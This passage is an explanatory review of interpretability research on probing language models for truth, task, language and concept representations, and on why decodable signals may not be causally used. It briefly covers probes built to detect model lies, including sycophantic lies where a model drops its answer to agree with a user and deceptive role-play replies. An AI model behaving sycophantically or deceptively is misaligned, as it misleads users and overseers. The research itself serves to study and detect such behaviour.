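Two results suggest that the probes were not just detecting plausible text. In the largest model, true negated statements about Spanish words tended to be less probable than false ones (a correlation of −0.89 between truth and probability), and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets.

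Marks and Tegmark also changed the internal states of the 13-billion-parameter model. They took the difference between its average states for true and false statements about cities and added it to its states for false statements about Spanish words. This moved the model's verdict 85% of the way to its usual verdict on true statements. However, a direction derived from likely and unlikely text that stated no facts moved it 70% of the way, so the intervention did not isolate truth very well.

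Early truth probes often failed on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions, which they found at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They approximate a statement's vector as

x = μ + τg + τps,

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction g points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while the polarity-sensitive direction s reverses when the statement contains "not".

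A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds g + s. In negated statements, truth lies along g − s, so the probe's success depends on

(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|².

A probe trained on affirmative statements transfers to negated ones if g is longer than s. If they are equally long, it does no better than guessing, and if s is longer, it labels true negated statements false. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, s explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and g about 10%, and the probe got nearly every negated statement backwards. At layer 12 the two shares were equal, and by the middle layers g dominated and the probe transferred well. Poulis and colleagues therefore think Bürger's two directions reflect a transitional stage in the model's processing.

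Bürger and colleagues trained on both affirmative and negated statements and reached 94% accuracy on topics left out of the training. Their method was also 94% accurate on 104 of the model's own replies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. But when they removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it no longer worked on other topics, so even their data contained topic-specific signals beside the shared one.

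### Evidence for separate directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, conclude instead that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". Using ten datasets and four versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, they trained probes to predict whether the model's own answer to a question was correct. Within a dataset the probes did well, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.95 on the three datasets they report in most detail. Between datasets, the probes transferred only when the tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts.

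Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found similar results with seven datasets and three models. Their main results come from layer 28, the last layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among three sets of general-knowledge questions, but probes for biology and mathematics did not transfer.

They also compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. Most pairs scored below 0.5, while two of the general-knowledge sets scored above 0.7. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports lower values for three kinds of question in five models, with no pair above 0.31 and most below 0.17.

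Azizian and colleagues call directions nearly orthogonal if their cosine is below 0.5, although a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of only 60°. In Qwen's 3,584-dimensional residual stream, unrelated directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 therefore suggests considerable overlap, but this comparison exaggerates it because activations vary mostly along a small number of directions. If they varied along only 100, unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in magnitude.

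The researchers may disagree partly because they studied different things. Marks and Tegmark, like Bürger and colleagues in most of their tests, asked whether a statement the model reads is true. Orgad, Azizian and their colleagues asked whether an answer the model has written is correct. When a model lacks the relevant fact, its internal state might show only that it is unsure, and that state could be quite different for a date than for a long calculation.

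But the type of task matters even for statements that a model reads. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and tested it on similar statements about five cities. At layer 25 its AUROC was only 0.57, although a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. In the same layer, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities. Sharing a subject is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. (The harder statements were also longer, which may explain some of the failure.)

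### What does failed transfer show?

A model might have several representations of truth, or it might have one that each probe mixes with other features of its training task. Or the probes might have learned something other than truth, such as whether the words in a sentence often occur together.

For an example of the second case, suppose a model adds (5, 0, 1) to its internal state for every true statement and subtracts it for every false one. In statements about cities, it also adds (5, 5, 0) for European cities and subtracts it for others. In statements about sums, it also adds (5, −5, 0) when the numbers are large and subtracts it when they are small.

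A probe trained on cities must ignore the continent, and the best direction is (5, −5, 2). A probe trained on sums must ignore the size of the numbers, which gives the direction (5, 5, 2). A probe trained on both tasks must ignore both, so it can use only the third entry, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). The table gives the three probes' scores for four sums, where a positive score means "true".

| Sum | Internal state | Cities probe | Sums probe | Joint probe |
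|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, large numbers | (10, −5, 1) | 77 | 27 | 1 |
| true, small numbers | (0, 5, 1) | −23 | 27 | 1 |
| false, large numbers | (0, −5, −1) | 23 | −27 | −1 |
| false, small numbers | (−10, 5, −1) | −77 | −27 | −1 |

The cities probe gets half of the sums wrong, and its cosine with the sums probe is 0.07. Yet the model represents truth the same way in both tasks, so failed transfer and nearly orthogonal probes don't show that a model has two representations.

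A joint probe can mislead in the opposite way by combining separate directions, as with the two notations for numbers. If two tasks had orthogonal truth directions v₁ and v₂, the single probe v₁ + v₂ would work on both. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up their separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets, as we would expect if the truth directions were orthogonal.

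Training on many tasks and testing on one that was left out is more informative. When Azizian and colleagues did this, performance dropped substantially on every dataset, and no weighted combination of the other six probes matched a probe trained on the target task. However, six tasks may be too few to train a probe to ignore what is irrelevant in a seventh. In an earlier study by Liu and colleagues (2024), which used more than 40 datasets, probes transferred well to new tasks.

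Successful transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained to separate lies from honest answers in Qwen2.5-1.5B on one subject (geography, science or history) worked perfectly on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, so the probe may have detected the template.

### General and specific directions together

To reconcile these findings, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has some truth directions that work across many kinds of task, some that work for only one, and others in between. The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics.

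A probe trained on any one of these transferred well to the others without having seen examples of them, which is better evidence of a shared representation than the success of a probe trained on all of them would be. But the same probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user. They did equally badly when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest and the researchers counted true statements as lies. A perfect probe for literal truth would score close to 0 on that test, because the statements labelled as lies are true, so these probes weren't simply tracking literal truth either.

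A probe trained on everything, including both kinds of lie, performed well throughout. Ying and colleagues then removed directions from the model's internal states, first those that worked for all domains and then those that worked for several. Probes trained on what remained were still accurate within a single domain but close to chance in others. This is good evidence that some information about truth is specific to a domain. The evidence for the general directions is weaker because, as Ying and colleagues note, each could be a sum of domain-specific ones.

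They also found a better way to compare probes. Ordinary cosine gives every dimension equal weight, including thousands along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead compute

wᵀΣu / √(wᵀΣw × uᵀΣu),

where w and u are the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much the activations vary along each direction. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data. In the example with cities and sums, it is 0.48 for the four sums, compared with an ordinary cosine of 0.07. It predicted almost all the variation in transfer (98%), while ordinary cosine predicted 56%. That is less surprising than it sounds, because a probe whose scores match those of an accurate probe must itself be accurate. But it does show that a low cosine is a poor reason to call two truth directions unrelated.

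Training can also change how much different tasks share a representation. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the representations of sycophancy and other kinds of falsehood overlapped more before the model's final training as a chat assistant. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies before that training and 0.62 after it.

Ying and colleagues tested which directions affect an 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers to factual questions by changing its activations at layer 15. On average, domain-specific directions raised the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and the general direction may have suited factual questions poorly because it came partly from sycophancy data. Still, the model may not use a direction in any task, even if that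 direction detects falsehood in many of them.

The evidence suggests that a model's representations of truth overlap across tasks but are not identical. The evidence for a shared direction is strongest for short factual statements and weakest when the model must count, calculate or judge its own answers.

### Knowing the task and being able to do it

A model can also have more than one representation of the task it is performing. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma V3 models prompts with several worked examples, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. The prompts never named the task, so the models had to infer it. Each question began with "Q:" and each answer with "A:".

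Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the internal states at these formatting tokens to identify which of 14 tasks the model was doing. They also copied the state at one of these tokens into the same position in a prompt with no examples, to see whether the model would then perform the task.

The probe could identify the task reliably at nearly every formatting token. Copying the state worked well mainly from the colon just before the answer, even though Li and colleagues searched for the best layer at each of the other tokens. For 12 of the 14 tasks, copying from that colon worked better with more examples. The main results were the same in Qwen3 models.

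The contrast suggests that the model keeps a lasting record of the task but forms a usable instruction only when it is about to answer. However, the probe may not be detecting a representation of the task, since it could distinguish translation into French from other tasks just by detecting French words. Copying one token's state also tests only what that state can do alone. In two counting tasks, even the state at the final colon, taken after 32 examples, recovered less than half of the accuracy the model had with the examples in view. The model may spread the information it needs for these tasks over several tokens.

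### Concepts shared across languages

The evidence for a single shared representation is better for the meanings of words. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate "book" from German to Italian and one to translate "lemon" from French to Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, and averaged the results over 200 pairs of prompts.

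| Layer of the copied state | Most likely output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

In the middle range, copying changed the language but not the concept. The model had apparently computed the output language before it moved the concept to the last token. The concept could still depend on language, because the model might translate directly from a German version of "book" to an Italian one.

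Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. If the state for a word is c + l, where c is the concept and l depends on the language, then averaging over k languages gives

c + (l₁ + l₂ + … + lₖ) / k.

If a model uses one representation of "book" for every language, averaging its internal states across languages should keep the concept at full strength and blur the language-specific parts, whereas separate representations for each language should all be weakened. Dumas and colleagues averaged the states from the word to be translated in five languages, then replaced the state at "lemon" in a French-to-Chinese prompt with the average. The model produced "book" in Chinese with a higher probability than when the state came from German alone. Averaging also helped in five other models, including Llama 2 70B.

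One of the five languages was Chinese, so the average included the model's state for the word it then had to produce, which may account for some of the improvement. But the German state alone also led to the right Chinese word, which is hard to explain unless the model represents the concept at least partly the same way in both languages. The test covers only the translation of single words, though, and a model could have a shared representation alongside others specific to each language.

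## How can one tell a carried-forward copy from a new representation?

Much of the evidence for several representations in language models comes from finding one concept at several layers. In a transformer, this can happen without any new computation, because each layer adds its result to the residual stream instead of replacing what was there. If h(l) is the stream after layer l, then

h(20) = h(5) + everything that layers 6 to 20 added.

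A probe that finds a concept at layer 20 may therefore be reading something that layer 5 wrote and no later layer deleted.

The residual stream can also carry much that the current task doesn't need. *What do your logits know?* (2026) tested models on questions about pictures. Probes on the stream recovered almost every property of a scene, including the colour and number of background objects, with near-perfect accuracy, whether or not the question was about that property. Each result comes from whichever layer worked best, so it doesn't show where the model computed the property.

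### Does the original survive?

Deleting information from the stream can be useful because many neurons share its limited dimensions. Elhage and colleagues point out that each MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that could have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions 100 to 1.

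Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, measured one such deletion. If b is the vector that a component wrote and a is the stream at some later point, the share of b that remains is

a · b / |b|².

Janiak and colleagues followed the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in the first layer of a four-layer model. The share of this output vector still present stayed near 1 through the second layer and fell close to 0 in the third, where six of the eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the vector. When the researchers removed the first-layer head's output from the input to those six heads, the share remaining after that step was 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the six heads' cancellation of the vector depended on reading it.

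This result comes from one head in one small model, and large models may not delete as much. Still, it shows the need to measure whether a head's output survives through later layers. A common shortcut estimates a component's effect on the output as if its contribution reached the end unchanged. Here the shortcut overstated the first head's effect, because the deleting heads largely cancelled it. Janiak and colleagues recommend checking such estimates with activation patching, and *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) adopts that procedure.

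A low share doesn't prove that the information has gone, though. A layer could delete it from one direction and write it along another.

### Comparing two layers

Suppose a researcher finds one direction for temporal order at layer 4 of a model and another at layer 12. Perhaps the one at layer 4 responds to words such as "before" and "after". Layer 12 might hold a copy of that signal, either unchanged or rotated to another direction. Or later layers might have computed a new feature that also responds to "She locked the door and drove off", where the order is clear without any time word.

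If layer 12 holds only one of these, the usual tests should give the following results.

| Test | Unchanged copy | Rotated copy | New feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine between the two directions | near 1 | low | low |
| layer 4's probe used at layer 12 | works | fails | fails |
| linear map from layer 4 to layer 12 | fits, and keeps the direction | fits, and changes the direction | fits badly |
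| crosscoder (one dictionary for both layers) | one feature, one direction | one feature, two directions | two features |

The cosine between two directions is the easiest measure to compute. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in magnitude, or 0.02 for a residual stream with 2,048 dimensions. Directions from different layers of one model can be compared this way because all the layers share the same stream. The comparison doesn't work between models because, as Elhage and colleagues note, rotating a model's whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour.

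A low cosine between the directions at two layers can't distinguish a rotated copy from a new feature. The cosine can also be low when the original is still fully intact. Suppose the average states for ordered and unordered texts differ by v at layer 4, where v has length 1. Later layers leave v unchanged and add a second signal w, which has length 3 and is at right angles to v. At layer 12 the averages differ by v + w, and the cosine between v and v + w is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

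In that case layer 4's probe would still work at layer 12, because v is still there, but it would detect only the surviving original and not the addition. A probe can also fail just because its threshold no longer fits. Suppose it classifies a text as "ordered" whenever the value along v is above 0. If later layers add 5 to every text's value, the probe will classify every text as ordered, even though the two groups are as far apart as before. The AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks the texts.

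A researcher can look for additions by training a linear probe on h(12) − h(4), which contains only what the layers in between added. Henry proposes a layer-by-layer analysis of such differences. If the probe can't recover temporal order from the difference, those layers added no linearly readable information about it. If it can, the layers may have computed something new, amplified the old signal, or deleted it. Deletion can produce this result because removing a signal v means adding −v, which depends on the concept as much as v does.

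Fitting a linear map means finding a matrix M such that M h(4) is close to h(12) over many texts. For 2,048 dimensions, M has about 4.2 million entries. With fewer texts than dimensions, it can usually fit any data perfectly, so only its accuracy on new texts is informative.

Even then, a new feature can look like an old one. Take two features a and b, each either 0 or 1, and a later layer that computes c, which is 1 only when both are 1. The best linear estimate of c is

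a/2 + b/2 − 1/4,

which gives −0.25 when both are 0, 0.25 when one is 1, and 0.75 when both are. If the four combinations are equally common, this explains two-thirds of the variation in c, and a threshold of 0.5 gets every case right. A linear probe could thus decode c perfectly at a layer before the model had computed it. If c were instead 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, no linear estimate would explain any of the variation. How well the map fits depends on what the later layer computes as well as on whether it computes anything.

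### One dictionary for many layers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions for one layer and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. If every layer has its own dictionary, a feature that persists across layers is listed once for each layer where it appears. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two features that persist through five layers and a third that the model computes from them partway through. Separate dictionaries need 13 entries in total for these three features.

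Their alternative, the crosscoder, learns one dictionary for all the layers. Let xₗ be the activation at layer l. The crosscoder computes

z = ReLU(Σ Eₗxₗ + b),

where the sum runs over the layers and ReLU replaces negative values with 0. It then rebuilds each layer as

Dₗz + cₗ.

Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the constants b and c to make the rebuilt activations accurate while keeping most entries of z at 0. Each feature has one activity, its entry in z, but a separate vector for each layer, its column in Dₗ. That vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at the layer. A crosscoder therefore treats two states as the same feature if they are active on the same inputs, even when their directions differ.

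The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says crosscoders separate features that persist unchanged from those that later computation modifies. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all the layers of an 18-layer model. Most features were strongest at one layer and weakened, often gradually, on either side of it. Their directions were much more stable across layers than chance but still drifted substantially, even where the feature stayed strong, so the model was not simply carrying them forward unchanged.

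Another crosscoder from Lindsey and colleagues compared the residual stream before an MLP with the MLP's output. The features fell into three clear groups: input only, output only, and shared. The output-only features were often more abstract. One responded to words for uniqueness in general, and its strongest inputs were features for particular words, such as "special". Shared features often had quite different directions in the input and output, which suggests that MLPs write many rotated copies of features in their input. Lindsey and colleagues describe all this as preliminary, at the level of a lab meeting.

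Grouping by activity can hide a second representation. If a model worked out temporal order by two separate routes whose results always agreed on the training texts, a crosscoder would probably merge them into one feature, and a parallel representation would look like a rotated copy. Only texts on which the two routes disagree, like the one about locking the door, could separate them. A dictionary can also leave out something the model needs. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) checks for this by passing a layer's state through the dictionary and measuring how far the model's output changes.

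The vector lengths can mislead too. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of four models. For each feature, they added up its vector lengths over the layers and divided by the largest, which gives 8 if the feature is equally strong at every layer and 1 if it exists at only one. In Pythia-410M the average was above 7. They then blanked out one layer at a time in the crosscoder's input and calculated the same ratio from the changes in each feature's activity. That ratio averaged about 2.

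Demou and colleagues conclude that standard crosscoders largely fail to find features that span layers. Their version ties the layers' vectors together and randomly blanks out layers during training. It roughly doubled the second ratio and found many more features with a clear meaning, such as one for US states and cities.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that a feature is local, though. The test measures what the crosscoder reads, and if a feature passes through all eight layers as a perfect copy, the crosscoder can read it from any one of them without using the others. One of the lowest-scoring features that Demou and colleagues list is a digit detector, and information about whether a token is a digit may well be available at every layer.

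### Two peaks for temporal order

The example of temporal order comes from Henry's study of 35 models and seven concepts, which also include credibility, causation and negation. For each concept, Henry used 250 pairs of contrasting texts and measured at every layer how far apart the two groups were:

S = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the groups' average states and s₁² and s₂² are the total variances within them. Henry cuts the curve of S at its low points between peaks and calls each segment a concept allocation zone. The average was 2.20 zones per concept per model. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order had two, with peaks at layers 4 and 12.

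A single representation, carried forward unchanged, can produce two peaks in S. Suppose the group averages stay exactly 3 units apart from layer 4 onwards, and the spread within the groups is 6 at layer 4, so S is 0.5. Unrelated content then raises the spread to 10 by layer 8, and S falls to 0.3. Later layers remove that content, which brings the spread back to 6 and S back to 0.5 by layer 12.

The directions at the peaks are better evidence. The average cosine between the shallow and deep directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 across concepts. If temporal order in Pythia-1.4B is typical, an unchanged copy can't be the whole explanation. But the deep direction could still contain the original with something added to it. If the addition is at right angles to the original, it must be 2.2 times as long as the original to give a cosine of 0.41, and about 8 times as long to give 0.12. Henry doesn't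 settle whether the two directions are distinct representations or one that rotates gradually.

Removing the concept's direction cut the separation by 46.5% in the early zone and 77.5% in the later one. Henry acknowledges a circularity in such tests, which remove the direction that defines the separation. Henry also predicted that shallow directions would reflect individual words and deep ones the meaning of whole phrases, but both had cosine similarities of only about 0.02 with the embeddings of relevant words.

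*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion paper, follows a concept's direction through a zone and tests the final direction at the next layer. Probing there beat probing at the peak in 341 of 493 cases (69%), but it beat a control matched for depth in only 53%. The benefit therefore seems to come from reading a deeper layer, not from waiting for the direction to settle.

All these figures come from the second version of the study, which differs greatly from the first. The average number of zones fell from 3.4 to 2.20. Henry also withdrew the claim that models switch abruptly between encodings, because changes of direction did not reliably coincide with the boundaries between zones. The cosines are now based on 34 of the 245 combinations of model and concept, although the new average implies that many more than 34 had more than one zone.

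The number of zones also depends on the detector. It assigns every layer to some zone, so being in one means nothing by itself, and it accepts a peak that stands out by as little as 0.5% of the curve's maximum. In GPT-2-XL, lowering that threshold from 10% to 0.5% raised the total across the seven concepts from 7 zones to 10. Henry scores each zone by its prominence, width and geometry, but the score doesn't measure causal importance. Ablating some high-scoring shallow zones had a negligible effect, while ablating some lower-scoring deep ones reduced separation by about 30%. A single language model wrote all the texts, so the results may partly reflect how that model portrays each concept.

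### Echoes

A model could also acquire several directions for a concept within one layer, by combining information from different words. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a layer that adds information about the previous token to the current one:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁.

The matrix A moves the previous token's features to new directions, so that they stay distinct from the current token's features. If v is the direction for red, then in "red car" the state at "red" has a component along v, and the state at "car" has one along Av. If A is random, v and Av are almost at right angles. A dictionary trained on such states would find 2m directions for m concepts. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features.

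An echo looks like a rotated copy by the tests above, because its cosine with the original is near 0 and the linear map A turns the original into the echo. But v means that the current word is red, while Av means that the previous word was red, so later layers may use them differently. In Wattenberg and Viégas's example, a probe for toxic text that reads only the last token might find the echo, even though the toxicity of the next word depends more on the original. The direction that best predicts the model's behaviour would then be a poor one for changing it. Their argument is mathematical and assumes an idealised network. They call it speculative, but think the design of attention makes echoes plausible.

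Echoes might explain some of Henry's results, because Henry read only the final token of each text. Attention heads at different layers could bring the same information about temporal order to that token through different matrices, producing a new direction each time without working out the order again. Comparing the directions at the final token with those at the tokens of the time words would help test this, but Henry did not systematically vary the token position.

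## Why can a probe succeed on a representation the model does not use?

Even if a researcher knows which of two representations is a copy, the model may not use either of them. A probe can't show whether it does, because a probe measures what information a state contains, not what later layers do with it. A probe can also score well because two quantities coincide in the data, or because the probe computes the answer itself.

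### Quantities that coincide in the data

In the grey-card example, the light reaching the eye, L, predicted the system's verdict perfectly under one lamp, although the verdict depended on the card's reflectance, R. The more the lamp's intensity, I, varies, the less closely L and R agree. Since log L = log R + log I, if an experimenter chooses cards and lamps independently, the correlation between log L and log R is

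s / √(s² + t²),

where s is the standard deviation of log R and t that of log I. With a single lamp the correlation is 1. It falls to 0.71 if the lamps vary as much as the cards, and to 0.32 if they vary three times as much.

A little variation may not expose the problem. With the four cards and two lamps of that example, a threshold of 25 on L gets seven of the eight combinations right, and a researcher who saw a score of 88% might attribute the one error to noise. A better test uses cases where the two quantities don't vary together, such as the two cards that both gave L = 40. A probe that reads L gets exactly one of them right, while a probe that reads R gets both.

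### A probe that works out the answer itself

Suppose a state holds L and I, but the system has not yet divided one by the other. A card counts as light if L / I is above 0.5, which is the same as

L − 0.5 × I > 0.

A linear probe with weights of 1 and −0.5 can therefore sort every card correctly under every lamp, even though the system hasn't computed reflectance. More flexible probes can do more of the computation themselves, and with enough parameters they can also memorise answers.

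Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure memorisation. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is

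accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's success is weaker evidence about ELMo because it could do almost as well on random tags. Cutting the network's hidden units from 1,000 to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

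A probe can be highly selective and still do the computation itself. The card probe above has only two weights and can't memorise random labels for many cards, so it would look very selective. Low selectivity can also mislead, because the control score may not come from the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that gets labels from the language model through a prompt instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

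Random labels should also preserve any shortcut that the researcher is worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in another, so they had detected more than position.

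### Information that nothing reads

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Probes still recovered the tense of new sentences with about 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Probes did about as well on networks trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with, and nothing in training pushed the networks to remove it. When one type of network started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%.

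It is harder to show that a model doesn't use information it has computed itself. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]). To close a bracket, the model has to identify the one it opened last. A probe could also predict how deeply the brackets were nested, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions for depth didn't reduce accuracy, but other interventions suggested that the model's attention uses them to find the right bracket. The model may therefore use the depth information without needing it to stay accurate.

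A single probe can also mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's choice between "True" and "False".

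### Is a stronger signal more important?

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to compute several features that mattered equally to the output. Their simplest network had four layers and 32 inputs, each 0 or 1. It was trained to output the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which is hard because changing any one of them reverses the answer. The two features were independent, each had its own output, and the network learned both perfectly.

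They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explained. For a feature that is present in a fraction p of the examples, the share is

p(1 − p) × d² / V,

where d is the distance between the average states with and without the feature, and V is the layer's total variance. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%, according to a follow-up, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. Each feature was present half the time, so the averages for the easy feature were roughly three times as far apart. When the researchers kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but its answers on the hard one were no better than chance.

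The order of learning explains part of the gap between the easy and hard features. The networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and training them on the hard feature first narrowed the gap without closing it. The networks can also compute the hard feature in several ways, each with its own intermediate patterns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of that feature's four inputs, the gap disappeared.

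Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from the formula, because p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the rare features and 0.25 for the common ones. With the same d, the rare features would therefore explain only 36% as much variance.

Several kinds of network showed the bias toward easy features, but not in every case. In one image experiment, shape accounted for more of the variance in ResNets' representations than colour did, although the networks learned colour faster.

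The network used both features despite the tenfold difference in variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse every answer about one feature, without changing any answer about the other, by shifting the hidden layer along that feature's direction. The output that reports the hard feature therefore does not use the easy feature, even though the easy feature accounts for half the layer's variance.

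This bias also affects probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal states. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' states with a label that both features predicted equally well, then tested them on data in which the features were no longer correlated. The more reliably the features had predicted the label, the more the classifiers relied on the easy one. So when two quantities coincide in a probe's training data, the probe will tend to pick up the stronger signal, regardless of which one the model uses.

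Comparisons of similarity structure have the same weakness. In the follow-up, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature, and very different from one that computed only the hard feature.

The follow-up's most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a way of calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. In a toy version that adds two digits, the sender adds a secret random digit to each and keeps only the last digit of each result. If the secret digits are 6 and 9, then 7 becomes 3 and 5 becomes 4. A computer adds 3 and 4 and returns 7. The secret digits add up to 15, so the sender subtracts 5 from 7 and gets 2, the last digit of 7 + 5. If the sender picks new secret digits every time, an encrypted 3 could stand for any digit. No probe on the computer's states could then do better than guessing the original digits, even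 though the computer adds correctly. Real schemes can carry out any algebraic calculation on encrypted data.

Lampinen and colleagues note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, which may help explain why real networks use simpler formats. There is little reason to expect a language model to contain one, but the example proves that a system can compute with a quantity that no ordinary probe can find.

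### Choosing the best layer

A probe scores highest at the layer where a concept is easiest to read, which may not be the layer the output depends on. Suppose a concept separates the averages of two groups of states by 14 units at layer 10 and by 4.5 units at layer 20. At both layers, unrelated content spreads each group normally around its average, with a standard deviation of 3 units. The best threshold then classifies 99% of states correctly at layer 10 and 77% at layer 20. Researchers who pick the layer with the highest score would choose layer 10, even if the output depends only on the representation at layer 20.

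The ranking of layers can also change when researchers account for memorisation by the probe. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). They suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which the probe uses to guess the tag. Sometimes accuracy can't rank the layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe that scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, although interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

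A probe may also work best at a layer well before the one that matters. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B conversations with partners who ranged from a high-school student to a professor but never stated their credentials. A probe identified the partner's level best at layer 8, with 79% accuracy against 25% for guessing, and was close to chance by layer 40. Patching in the difference between two levels at layer 8 had 1% of the full effect on a readout at the last layer, compared with 86% at layer 36.

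The measure itself produces some of that rise, because a patch at the readout's own layer must have the full effect. The readout was also a probe, at a depth where the partner's level was barely decodable. The change in the model's predicted next tokens is better evidence. Late patches replaced about a third of the five most likely tokens, while patches at layer 8 replaced almost none. But the study covers only one model and 28 conversations, all written by a version of the same model.

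*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, the states at the objects' positions influenced the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the same positions, but those states no longer influenced the answer.

### The same problem in brain imaging

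A classifier trained on brain scans is also a probe. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* (2016) distinguishes information that an experimenter can extract from a scan from information that the rest of the cortex uses. One way to connect the two is to check whether the decodable pattern is related to people's performance on individual trials.

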